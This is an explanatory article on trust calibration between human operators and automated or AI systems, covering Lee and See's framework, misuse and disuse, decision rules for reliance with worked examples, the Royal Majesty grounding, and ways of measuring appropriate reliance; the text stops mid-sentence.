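# Trust calibration between human operators and AI systems

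## What does it mean to trust a machine to the right degree?

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how well the machine will perform in the case at hand. Researchers in human factors, a field between engineering and psychology that studies how people work with technical systems, have written about trust in machines since the 1970s. They first focused on industrial plant and aircraft, and more recently on AI systems that read medical scans, advise on decisions or write software. The subject remains active because people sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little.

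*Trust in Automation*, a widely cited review by Lee and See (2004), begins with examples of too much trust and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In paper mills that were switching to computer control, some operators rejected the new automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit. The second case comes from a 1988 book by Shoshana Zuboff. One operator told her about judging a boiler by its sound and the fire by its colour, and about feeling uncomfortable away from those sights and smells. Computerisation had taken away the evidence this operator used to judge the plant, so the unease was not simply stubbornness.

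More trust would have helped in the mills but made things worse on the ship, so the amount of trust is the wrong thing to aim at. Lee and See's first piece of design advice is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." In the rest of their framework, they try to define "appropriate."

### Trust, reliance and the steps between them

An operator is the person who uses or supervises a system and decides whether to act on its output: a ship's officer, a radiologist whose software marks possible tumours, a programmer who reviews code that an AI system wrote. Trust, as Lee and See define it, is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. "Agent" is a broad word here and covers a machine as well as a person who acts on one's behalf. Both conditions in the definition do some work. If an operator can check every result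 instantly and for nothing, no uncertainty remains for trust to deal with, and if nothing she cares about hangs on the result, she is not vulnerable. (Some philosophers keep the word for a stricter relation between persons and hold that one can only rely on a machine.)

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Trustworthiness consists of the properties that make a machine worth trusting. Everyday speech does not clearly distinguish trust, reliance and trustworthiness, and neither did much of the research literature. Lee and See found that some writers treated trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to act, and a few as the vulnerable position a person is in after acting. The most widely used definition at the time, published by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, was of the second kind, describing trust as the willingness to be vulnerable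 to another party's actions.

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a scheme borrowed from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs give rise to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. For example, a plant operator can run a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. She has watched the controller hold the flow steady for a month, and her colleagues speak well of it. These beliefs lead her to feel that it will do the job, and this attitude is trust. She then decides to use it on the next shift, which is an intention. Switching it on when the shift comes is the behaviour, and only this step is reliance.

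Separating the steps matters because other factors can intervene between them. Our operator may trust the controller and still run the pump by hand because she believes she does it better, or because setting up the controller takes more effort than it saves. She may intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or engage it in the wrong mode. Trust can therefore be high while reliance is low, and the reverse also happens. An operator with several alarms sounding at once may hand the pump to a controller she distrusts because she has no attention to spare for it. Another may turn on a system she doubts and accept worse results for a while to learn how it behaves, which Lee and See include in their model as exploratory behaviour.

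This is the reason not to define trust as an intention or an act. Under such a definition, the overloaded operator would count as trusting and the self-confident one as distrustful, and a manager who treated the usage log as a record of trust would try to change the wrong thing. Defining trust as willingness can still be useful. The two definitions can be combined if a person's willingness results from weighing their attitude against the risk of the moment. But the attitude has to come first if we want to ask whether it is accurate.

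### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is one of three measures Lee and See use to describe how well trust fits a machine. It is the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. An operator who expects a fault detector to miss about one fault in ten has well-calibrated trust if it does miss about one in ten. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, good calibration is the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, where trust exceeds what the machine can do, and points below it represent undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust. The graph is somewhat idealised, since trust is an attitude and has no natural unit that can be compared with an error rate, but it does show whether a person trusts the machine too much or too little.

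Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a hospital replaces a program that misses one tumour in three with one that misses one in fifty, and a radiologist's trust hardly changes, her trust has poor resolution. Trust can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. Suppose an inspector supervises two systems, one right in 95 per cent of cases and the other in 65 per cent, and expects 80 per cent from each. His average expectation is correct, but he undertrusts the better system and overtrusts the worse, so he will spend time checking the better system that he should spend on the other.

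Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function, mode or moment rather than to the system as a whole. It can be functional, as when a driver trusts a car to keep its lane but not to detect a cyclist. It can also be temporal, as when a pilot's trust in a camera-based landing aid falls as fog comes in and returns when the fog lifts. Lee and See think that resolution and specificity matter most where a machine's performance depends heavily on context. That seems right, because any single level of trust is then too high in some situations and too low in others.

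### Misuse and disuse

Overtrust and undertrust are attitudes. The corresponding behaviours are called misuse and disuse, terms that come from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and it can take the form of a failure to monitor the machine or a biased decision. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they identify false alarms as a common cause. Designers who set an alarm to miss nothing often forget how rare the danger is, so most of the alarms are false and operators stop responding.

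Lee and See adopted both terms with a slightly different emphasis. For them, misuse occurs when people inadvertently violate assumptions the automation depends on and rely on it inappropriately. A botanist who takes an identification program trained on European plants to Brazil and believes its answers has misused it in this sense, even if the program is excellent in Europe. They also concede that it is a simplification to speak of using or not using a machine, because much automation has many modes and people rely on it by degrees.

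Trust and behaviour are only loosely linked. Overtrust may lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but workload or lack of time can break the connection. Calibrated trust also does not guarantee appropriate reliance in the strict sense used in much of the AI literature, which is accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An operator may know that a system errs one time in twenty without knowing which of today's answers are wrong. To do better, she needs information about the particular case as well as the system.

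Parasuraman and Riley also described automation abuse, a term later writers have used less. Automation abuse occurs when designers automate functions, and managers install the result, without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the automation, made up of whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can itself promote misuse and disuse. The term is worth keeping, if only because "misuse" and "disuse" make it tempting to blame the operator for every fault.

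### What trust can rest on

Operators need evidence to match their trust to a system's capability. Lee and See divide this evidence into performance, process and purpose, the three kinds that Lee and Neville Moray had set out in 1992.

Performance is what the system does, now and in the past. Lee and See put reliability, predictability and ability under this heading. For a program that reads chest X-rays, performance would include how often its findings agreed with the later diagnosis, and whether it did as well last week as last year. Performance is tied to a task, so a good record of detecting pneumonia is weak evidence that the program can detect fractures.

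Process is how the system works, specifically whether its methods suit the situation and the operator's goals. A radiologist has evidence about process if she knows that the program responds to the texture of the lung and not to a mark that one hospital prints on its films. Lee and See argue that when trust is based on process, it shifts from particular actions to the agent itself. The equivalent in trust between people is integrity, the sense that a colleague acts on principles one can accept.

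Purpose covers what the designers built the system to do and whether the operator is using it that way. If they built the X-ray program to screen adults, the radiologist has reason to be cautious with a child's scan even before she has seen the program make an error. In trust between people, the counterpart of purpose is benevolence. We trust a friend partly because the friend means well. A machine has no intentions of its own, and Lee and See count this as a basic difficulty in applying ideas about human trust to automation. They answer that a machine still embodies its designers' intentions, and that an operator can learn those intentions if someone communicates them.

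People reason from one kind of evidence about a machine to another. A long run of correct readings suggests a sound method, and a sound method suggests that the next reading will be correct. Trust tends to be stable when these inferences agree with what the operator observes, and it suffers when they conflict. Trust that rests on a single basis can be volatile. For example, an operator who knows only that a machine has always worked has no other reason to trust it when it fails, and cannot tell whether the failure was a one-off or the start of a pattern.

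### From control rooms to AI

The idea that trust governs people's dealings with machines, as it does their dealings with each other, goes back at least to Thomas Sheridan in 1975. Bonnie Muir developed it further in 1987. She treated operators' trust as well or badly calibrated, and considered how designers and trainers might improve it, for instance by making a machine's trustworthiness easier to perceive and giving users realistic expectations of its competence. Muir also argued that trust in a machine grows in stages like those psychologists had described in close relationships, beginning with predictability, then dependability, and finally faith.

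Lee and See later disputed the idea that trust develops in a fixed order from predictability to dependability to faith. Unlike two people meeting for the first time, an operator who receives a new machine usually has a written statement of its purpose, and may have no record of its performance. Trust can then begin with purpose, which is close to faith, and rest on experience only later. In their view, predictability, dependability and faith correspond to kinds of information, and trust develops according to whichever kind the operator has.

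After Muir, Parasuraman and Riley shifted attention from trust as an attitude to how people actually use automation. They treated trust as one influence on use, alongside mental workload and risk, and thought use was hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ greatly. In 2004, Lee and See joined the two lines of work by treating trust as an attitude that guides misuse and disuse without fully determining them.

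Lee and See call automation trustworthy if it performs efficiently and reliably, and "trustable" if it helps people trust it accurately. They also saw that these two goals can conflict, a problem that has become more pressing since. The best-performing algorithm may be too complex for any operator to follow, in which case a simpler, weaker one might give better results when a person has to work with it. They left the question of how often this happens to further research.

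Researchers had good reason to apply this framework to AI. Lee and See hold that trust matters most when a machine is too complex to understand completely and the situation requires people to adapt, and less in stable settings where people can follow procedures. A system trained on data, rather than programmed with explicit rules, fits that description better than a pump controller does, since even its developers often cannot explain a given output. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* makes the connection for medicine, where AI recommendations may bear on urgent decisions about diagnosis, triage and treatment, and where people must weigh them against a clinician's guidance and their own experience. The paper argues that trust calibration becomes a central problem of human factors in such settings.

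The fit is imperfect, mostly because of purpose. A pump controller has one job, which its manual states. Someone who uses a general-purpose language model for both legal advice and budgeting learns little from knowing what its developers built it for, and needs to trust it to a different degree for each task. Such a model also converses, and Lee and See observed that people may attribute intentions and motives to machines as the machines take on human characteristics such as speech. Users may therefore judge what the model is for by its manner, which designers can make friendly without making the answers more reliable.

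## How far should an operator rely on a system, given its reliability and its input?

Appropriate reliance, in the strict sense, means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. A researcher can score this afterwards, but an operator cannot follow it as a rule because she has to decide whether to act on an output before she knows whether it is right. She should rely on the system when its chance of being right in this case, weighted by the seriousness of each kind of error, is better than her own.

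*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on AI advice and explanations, defines "strategy-graded reliance": accepting a recommendation is appropriate when one expects the AI to outperform the human, and inappropriate otherwise. In its example, a person has been right 60 per cent of the time and an AI 99.999 per cent. If the person is unsure of an answer, she should presumably take the AI's. She will then accept a wrong answer about once in 100,000 cases. Judged by the outcome alone, she will have over-relied in that case, even though she had no better policy.

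If all errors cost the same, the rule only requires comparing two probabilities, but their costs usually differ. Suppose a technician examines insects from crop traps and decides whether each one is a pest. A needless spraying costs $50 and a missed pest costs $500. In 100 cases, an identification program makes 5 errors, all missed pests, while the technician makes 20, all needless sprayings. The program's errors cost $2,500 and hers cost $1,000, so she should rely on herself even though she is wrong four times as often. In general, the operator multiplies the chance of each kind of error by its cost, adds up the results separately for the system and for herself, and relies on whichever has the lower total.

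An operator may also rely on a system less because of how others will judge her. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who gives a first answer, sees the AI's, and can switch. If she cares only about accuracy, she should switch whenever her confidence in her own answer is no higher than the AI's accuracy. But if an evaluator can see her switch and would think less of her for it, the cutoff drops by the size of that penalty. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time and a penalty equivalent to 20 percentage points, she switches only when her confidence is 75 per cent or less. A worker who is 80 per cent confident therefore keeps her own answer. Her choice is rational given the penalty, but it makes the final answer less likely to be correct, and more information about the AI's accuracy would not change it.

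### Reliability for inputs like this one

Reliability is the share of cases of a stated kind in which a system performs correctly. The system's "chance of being right in this case" is its reliability on cases like the one the operator faces, not its overall average.

Suppose the technician's program now names the species of each insect from a photograph, and all errors are equally serious. Seventy per cent of the photographs are clear, and 30 per cent are degraded by blur or dirt on the lens. The program is right on 95 per cent of the clear ones and 60 per cent of the degraded ones. The technician looks at the insect itself through a magnifying glass, so she is right 80 per cent of the time regardless of the photograph's quality.

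| Policy | Right on clear inputs | Right on degraded inputs | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rely on the program | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always rely on it | 95% | 60% | 84.5% |
| Rely on it only when the input is clear | 95% | 80% | 90.5% |
| Rely on it when the input looks clear, with one judgement in five wrong | 92% | 76% | 87.2% |

The overall figures are averages weighted by how common each kind of photograph is. Always relying on the program, for example, gives 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5. A technician who knew only that average would be right to rely on the program every time, since 84.5 is higher than her own 80. She would gain another six points by knowing which photographs are degraded.

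The last row is closer to real life, because nobody sorts inputs perfectly. If she misjudges one photograph in five, she uses the program on four-fifths of the clear ones and her own judgement on the rest, which makes her right on 92 per cent of them. On degraded photographs, the same error rate brings her down to 76 per cent. She still does better than by always relying on the program, but if she misjudges more than about 36 per cent of photographs, she should use it for all of them. An operator who is poor at recognising bad input can therefore lower accuracy by choosing when to rely on the system.

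*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides an operator's loss into the part caused by relying on the system too much or too little and the part caused by failing to tell cases apart. The technician in the last row relies on the program for 62 per cent of photographs, whereas the best policy relies on it for 70 per cent. Had she relied on it for the same share but chosen only clear photographs, she would have scored 89.3 per cent. So of the 3.3 points she loses against the best policy, 2.1 come from relying on the program for the wrong photographs and 1.2 from relying on it too seldom. Urging her to trust the program more would address only the 1.2 points.

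Applying the rule also requires an estimate of the operator's own accuracy. *In Search of Verifiability* warns that team performance may fall if people misjudge how accurate they are relative to the AI. A technician who believes she is right 97 per cent of the time will overrule the program on clear photographs too, and her score will fall to 80.

### When does checking pay?

Operators can often check an output instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. A check is worth making when

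chance of error × cost of the error × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check.

Suppose a wrong identification costs $200, and a specialist who charges $20 catches nine errors in ten. The program is wrong on 5 per cent of clear photographs, so a check saves an average of 0.05 × $200 × 0.9 = $9, which is less than the fee. On degraded photographs, the technician uses her own identification, which is wrong 20 per cent of the time. A check then saves an average of $36, so she should pay for it. A check is worth the fee when the error rate is above about 11 per cent, whether the program or the technician made the identification.

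The formula leaves out the possibility that a check overturns a correct answer, which would count as a further loss. It does show how much depends on the third term. A check that repeats the original mistake can't catch it, so it is worth nothing however little effort it takes.

### Alarms for rare events

A single figure for reliability is especially misleading when a system looks for something rare. Suppose 1 trap in 100 contains an invasive beetle. A detector raises an alarm for 90 per cent of the traps that contain the beetle (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90 per cent of those that don't (its specificity). Out of 10,000 traps, 100 contain the beetle, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean traps. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are therefore correct, or about 8 per cent. Of the 8,920 traps the detector doesn't flag, 8,910 are clean, or 99.9 per cent.

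The detector is "90 per cent reliable" on infested and clean traps alike, but the operator should trust it far more when it gives no alarm than when it gives one. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explainable AI, reports a similar point about systems that identify friendly soldiers. Researchers have to assess reliance on a "friendly" reading separately from reliance on an "unknown" reading, because "unknown" does not identify the soldier.

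The operator should still respond to the alarms if a missed beetle costs much more than a needless search. If a needless search of a field costs $50 and a missed beetle costs $5,000, then over the 10,000 traps, never searching costs $500,000 in missed beetles, and searching every field costs $495,000 in needless searches. Searching only after an alarm costs $99,500. With these error rates, searching after an alarm saves money whenever a miss costs more than 11 times as much as a needless search, while searching after silence saves money only if a miss costs more than 891 times as much.

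Accuracy alone would point the wrong way here. Someone who declared every trap clean without looking would be right 99 per cent of the time, against the detector's 90, and would find no beetles at all. (Whether operators keep responding after eleven false alarms for every true one is another matter.)

### How input fails

Bad input is often much harder to spot than the technician's blurred photograph. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines this problem in autonomous military systems. To perform as intended, such a system must collect data that are complete, accurate, relevant, and consistent with the data its developers built and tested it to handle, and each of these conditions can fail.

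A system's input data may be missing or corrupted. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Holland Michel gives the example of a weapon meant only for use against other machines, which may target people if it collects incomplete data about a building. Data can be corrupted when, for example, the reflection of a headlight in fog spoils a camera image.

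Irrelevant data are harder to notice because nothing is wrong with the data themselves. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, imagine a program that has learned to tell two kinds of enemy vehicle apart by their camouflage, although the enemy uses several patterns on both kinds. The camera records the pattern accurately, but the pattern doesn't show which kind of vehicle it is.

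An adversary can manipulate data too. Popular Science describes researchers who put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign to make the 3 look more like an 8. A Tesla in self-driving mode then accelerated to 85 mph. Other researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition program classified the apple as an iPod.

Finally, the input may be sound but unlike anything in the development data. In the example from Tomsett and colleagues, the enemy introduces a new camouflage pattern. Nobody can guarantee how the program will perform on such images, because it was tested on a different population of images. A similar problem arises when data becomes outdated. According to the Tech Policy Press commentary *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed*, a preliminary military investigation traced a strike on a school to a database that had wrongly listed it as a military facility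 for at least a decade. Whatever part AI played in the strike, a program reading that record would not have flagged it as unusual.

A system may not detect that its input has failed, because wrong data can be well formed. An ordinary classifier also assigns every image to one of the categories it has learned, so it labels a new kind of vehicle as a familiar one. Developers can build systems that estimate how far an input lies from their training data, as Tomsett and colleagues recommend. They distinguish uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge from the uncertainty of a coin toss, which more data would not reduce. How well operators use such estimates depends on how the system displays them.

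Testing helps with the failures it uncovers. Popular Science reported that in a demonstration in October 2020, a company's targeting algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers who know about that fault can watch for it. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, and no test ever included radiators, they have no reason to doubt the output until it is too late. Holland Michel calls such failures "known unknowns" because one can be sure that some will occur, but not which. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, add that testing cannot necessarily cover every problem a complex system might meet in a complex environment. An operator should therefore treat a test result as a measure of the system's reliability on inputs like those tested, and expect the system to be less reliable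 on others.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

Input failures can be just as hard to notice in a much simpler machine. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, had no machine learning on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the accident in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

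The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot took its position from a GPS receiver. Within about an hour, the cable to the GPS antenna had come apart, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps and showed "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The officers later testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them during their watches.

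The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read the mark. They expected a receiver that had lost its satellites to send blank fields or stop sending. The autopilot therefore kept steering by the estimated position as if it came from satellites. An east-north-easterly wind and the sea pushed the ship steadily off its track, while the map on the console showed it on course.

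Most of the bridge's safeguards against this kind of error depended on the input that had failed, so in the terms of the checking rule they had no chance of catching it. The autopilot made its own calculation of the ship's position and would sound an alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was using dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS.

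The officers could have caught the error by comparing GPS with the ship's Loran-C receiver, which finds position from radio stations on land and showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking them. The accident cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. Even if the chance of a serious GPS error on a given watch was only 1 in 10,000, a comparison almost certain to catch it would have been worth about $700 and taken perhaps a minute of an officer's time.

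False input also distorted how the officers read other evidence. On the evening of 10 June the chief officer saw a radar target about when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck some 17 miles to the west. He had identified it partly by the GPS position, so the sighting could not confirm that position. On the next watch, lookouts reported red lights to the second officer, who did nothing. He never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. When a lookout later reported blue and white water ahead, he again did nothing. At 22:25 the ship ran aground without injuries near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was.

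The satellite signal first dropped out at 12:52 on 9 June, about 33½ hours before the ship ran aground, so the 24 hours of drifting that Lee and See report is too short. The NTSB's figure of "more than 34 hours" is consistent with counting from the noon departure.

The NTSB attributed the accident to the officers' overreliance on the automation, to poor training, to defects in the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it, and to the second officer's failure to act on the signs. It suggested that the officers might have thought a second source of position unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. But its antenna had been connected during that time, so its record did not show how accurate the displayed position would be after a day and a half of dead reckoning in a crosswind.

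### Where the rule is hard to apply

The worked examples assume that someone knows how reliable the system is on each kind of input, but nobody may know this for a new system or a rare kind of input. Even thirty correct answers in a row on degraded photographs are, by the usual statistical standard, compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 per cent. The operator then has a range for the system's accuracy instead of a single figure. She can still apply the rule if her own accuracy lies outside that range, but if it lies inside, she has reason to check more often or to try the system first where errors do little harm. She also has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count, which is itself difficult.

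The figures also change while people work. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College article, cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable. Operators who mostly watch a screen may lose concentration, and their unused skills may decay. If so, a more reliable system lowers the operator's own accuracy and her chance of catching an error, and a comparison she made when the system arrived will be out of date a year later.

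Pfaff is mainly concerned with outputs that nobody can yet check. He thinks reliability works reasonably well as a basis for trust when a system classifies objects, describes current conditions or summarises information. An operator can in principle find out whether a program has identified a vehicle correctly, even if she is unsure at the time. Reliability works less well as a basis for trusting a battle plan or an assessment of what an enemy intends. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution.

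For mysteries he proposes that commanders ask whether the whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures fits its environment. An arrangement fits if it presents relevant information accurately and intelligibly, produces plausible explanations that suit the context, and gives people feedback that leads them to revise those explanations in time. These are sensible things to watch, but they don't replace the reliance rule. A commander with one plan from a machine and another from a staff officer still has to choose between them, and "fit" gives no common scale for comparing them.

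The line between puzzles and mysteries is also less sharp than the article suggests. A forecast that a bridge will be passable tomorrow is about the future, but by tomorrow evening someone can mark it right or wrong, and after a few hundred such forecasts the system has a track record. Plans are harder to check, because the commander carries out only one and never learns how the others would have gone. An operator can at least test parts of a plan, such as the distances, the supply figures and the short-term predictions it depends on.

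Agreement between an operator and a system is also weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose the technician and her program are answering a yes-or-no question about clear photographs, and she is right 80 per cent of the time and the program 95 per cent. If their errors are independent, the answers they agree on are right 98.7 per cent of the time. If the program errs only on insects that she also gets wrong, they agree on 85 photographs in 100 and are both wrong on 5 of those. The answers they agree on are then right about 94 per cent of the time, slightly less than the program's overall 95 per cent. Her agreement adds no assurance in this case, though she will probably feel more confident because of it.

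*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. Overall, the teams missed only 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to gain from correct AI advice, but this rose to 64.5 per cent when one AI confirmed a wrong human answer. Researchers can also easily miss errors that a person and an AI share. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does not count cases where a person's first answer already matches the AI's as valid evidence of reliance, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it. That is reasonable for measuring reliance, but it excludes every case in which the person and the AI began with the same wrong answer.

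## How can one tell whether an operator's trust is well calibrated?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to infer it from what operators say about their trust, how they use a system's output, and how good the resulting decisions are. Any of these three measures can look satisfactory while the operator's trust is badly calibrated.

### What operators say

The best-known trust questionnaire comes from a 1998 US Air Force report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and appeared in a journal in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Jian and colleagues started from words that people associate with trust and concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension.

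The scale has known weaknesses. According to George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales, the original team tested single words, and it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements built from them. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the scale is skewed toward positive ratings. The skew does little harm when comparing two groups who fill in the same form, but it matters when judging whether operators trust a system too much. Even an unbiased score could not show whether trust is too high, because an average of 5.4 out of 7 cannot be compared with a system that is right 80 per cent of the time. Asking people how many of the next 20 outputs they expect to be right would at least give a number that can be compared with the system's actual accuracy.

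Answers to questionnaires are also only loosely related to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between how far people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so their answers accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in what they did. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone received AI advice, and about half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. The two groups reported almost identical trust, 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, yet the group with highlighting switched to correct advice more often.

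### What operators do

Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80. Two operators each accept 80 of its answers and reverse the other 20.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Share of all outputs accepted | 80% | 80% |
| Final answers right | 100 | 68 |

The two operators have the same reliance rate, and it matches the system's reliability. Both might also say, correctly, that the system is right 80 per cent of the time. But Operator B accepts the same share of wrong outputs as of correct ones, which is what she would do on average if she picked 80 outputs at random. Accepting everything would have raised her score to 80. Matching one's acceptance rate to a system's reliability is therefore a losing policy for someone who can't tell its good outputs from its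 bad ones, even though it sounds like good calibration.

To tell Operator A from Operator B, a researcher needs to measure both how often operators accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) sets out these two rates for lawyers who use AI. Operator A scores 100 per cent on both, while Operator B scores 80 per cent on the first and 20 per cent on the second. The second rate is hard to measure for a written document. A lawyer can look up a citation to find out whether the AI invented it, but somebody has to redo the research to discover that a draft omits a controlling precedent. A study that counts only the errors visible on the page will therefore overstate the share of errors that lawyers catch.

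There is even less evidence of calibration when an operator delegates a whole task without looking at individual outputs. A log shows how often she used the system, but not whether she would have recognised its mistakes.

The quality of the final decisions does separate A from B, but it can hide other differences. An operator who ignores the system and is right on 80 questions by herself gets the same score as one who accepts every output. Scores can also rise without any improvement in judgement, because when most advice is correct, people score higher by following more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without (40.0 per cent), and the study found no evidence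 that explanations helped them tell correct advice from incorrect.

### Two rates for changes of mind

Schemmer and colleagues propose to record what a person would have decided alone. She gives a first answer, sees the advice, and gives a final answer. Suppose a trainee technician decides whether each of 100 insects is a pest, with a program to advise her:

| Her first answer | Program's advice | Cases | Her final answer |
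|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps hers in all 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 12, keeps hers in 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Switches in 3, keeps hers in 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps hers in all 10 |

An operator identifies 100 insects, giving a first answer for each and then a final answer after seeing a program's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often someone whose first answer is wrong switches to correct advice. She does so in 12 of 20 cases, or 60 per cent. Relative self-reliance is how often someone whose first answer is right keeps it when the advice is wrong. She does so in 7 of 10 cases, or 70 per cent. The other 70 cases count towards neither measure because the advice matched her first answer. Her final answers agree with the program on 85 of the 100 insects, although its advice changed her mind on only 15.

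Leaving out those 70 cases can reverse the conclusion about her. An older method counts every wrong output that ends up as the final answer as over-reliance and every correct output that she rejects as under-reliance. By that method she over-relies on 13 of 20 wrong outputs (65 per cent) and under-relies on 8 of 80 correct ones (10 per cent), so she seems to trust the program far too much. By Schemmer and colleagues' method she gives in to wrong advice 30 per cent of the time and ignores correct advice 40 per cent of the time, so if anything she seems to trust it too little. The ten errors that she and the program share account for most of the difference. She made them before seeing any advice, so Schemmer and colleagues do not count them as over-reliance.

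Both methods are widely used. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used one method, ten used the other, and two examined whether the machine's influence helped or harmed the final decision. Because the methods differ, two studies can report opposite problems in people who behaved identically.

The two rates also need to be considered together, because someone who always switches scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second, and someone who never switches does the reverse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the first rate and lowered the second, so either figure alone would have been misleading.

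Comparing the rates tests discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. The trainee has some, since she switches to correct advice 60 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 30 per cent of the time. The people in the hotel-review experiment who saw no highlighting had almost none, switching to correct advice in 29.6 per cent of cases and to wrong advice in 28.1 per cent. People who kept their first answer seven times in ten, whatever the advice, would have resisted wrong advice about as often as this group did (71.9 per cent), though Schemmer and colleagues took that figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlighting, the switching rates were 38.9 and 30.6 per cent, a wider gap. Participants in both groups had little to go on, because on their own they judged only about 55 per cent of the reviews correctly.

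Asking people for a first answer may make them reluctant to change it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered the rate of switching in their experiment. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for a first answer. A radiologist whose screen shows the program's marks from the start never makes a separate first judgement, so rates from such experiments only approximate how she works.

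### What the mistakes cost

The two rates do not show how well anyone could have done with the same information. The trainee ends with 79 right answers, more than her own 70 but one fewer than the program's 80. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Ziyang Guo and colleagues, compares her with an ideal decision-maker who sees what she sees and chooses between her first answer and the program's. The comparison shows how much of her shortfall comes from following the program too seldom and how much from following it on the wrong insects.

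Only the 30 disagreements matter, since otherwise there is nothing to choose. Suppose the one useful clue is the quality of the photograph that the program worked from. In 20 of the disagreements the photograph is clear, and the program is right on 18. In the other 10 it is blurred, and the trainee is right on 8. Adding the 60 cases in which both are right gives four scores:

| | Right out of 100 |
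|---|---|
| Always following the better of the two (the program) | 80 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 86 |
| Ideal decision-maker who may follow the program only as often as the trainee does | 82 |
| The trainee | 79 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the program on all 20 clear photographs and the trainee's own answer on the blurred ones. The trainee sides with the program in only 15 disagreements. If the ideal decision-maker had to stop at 15, she would spend them all on clear photographs and score 82 on average. The gap between 86 and 82 is the cost of following the program too seldom, and the gap between 82 and 79 is the cost of choosing the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the most that combining the two could have gained, here 86 − 80 = 6:

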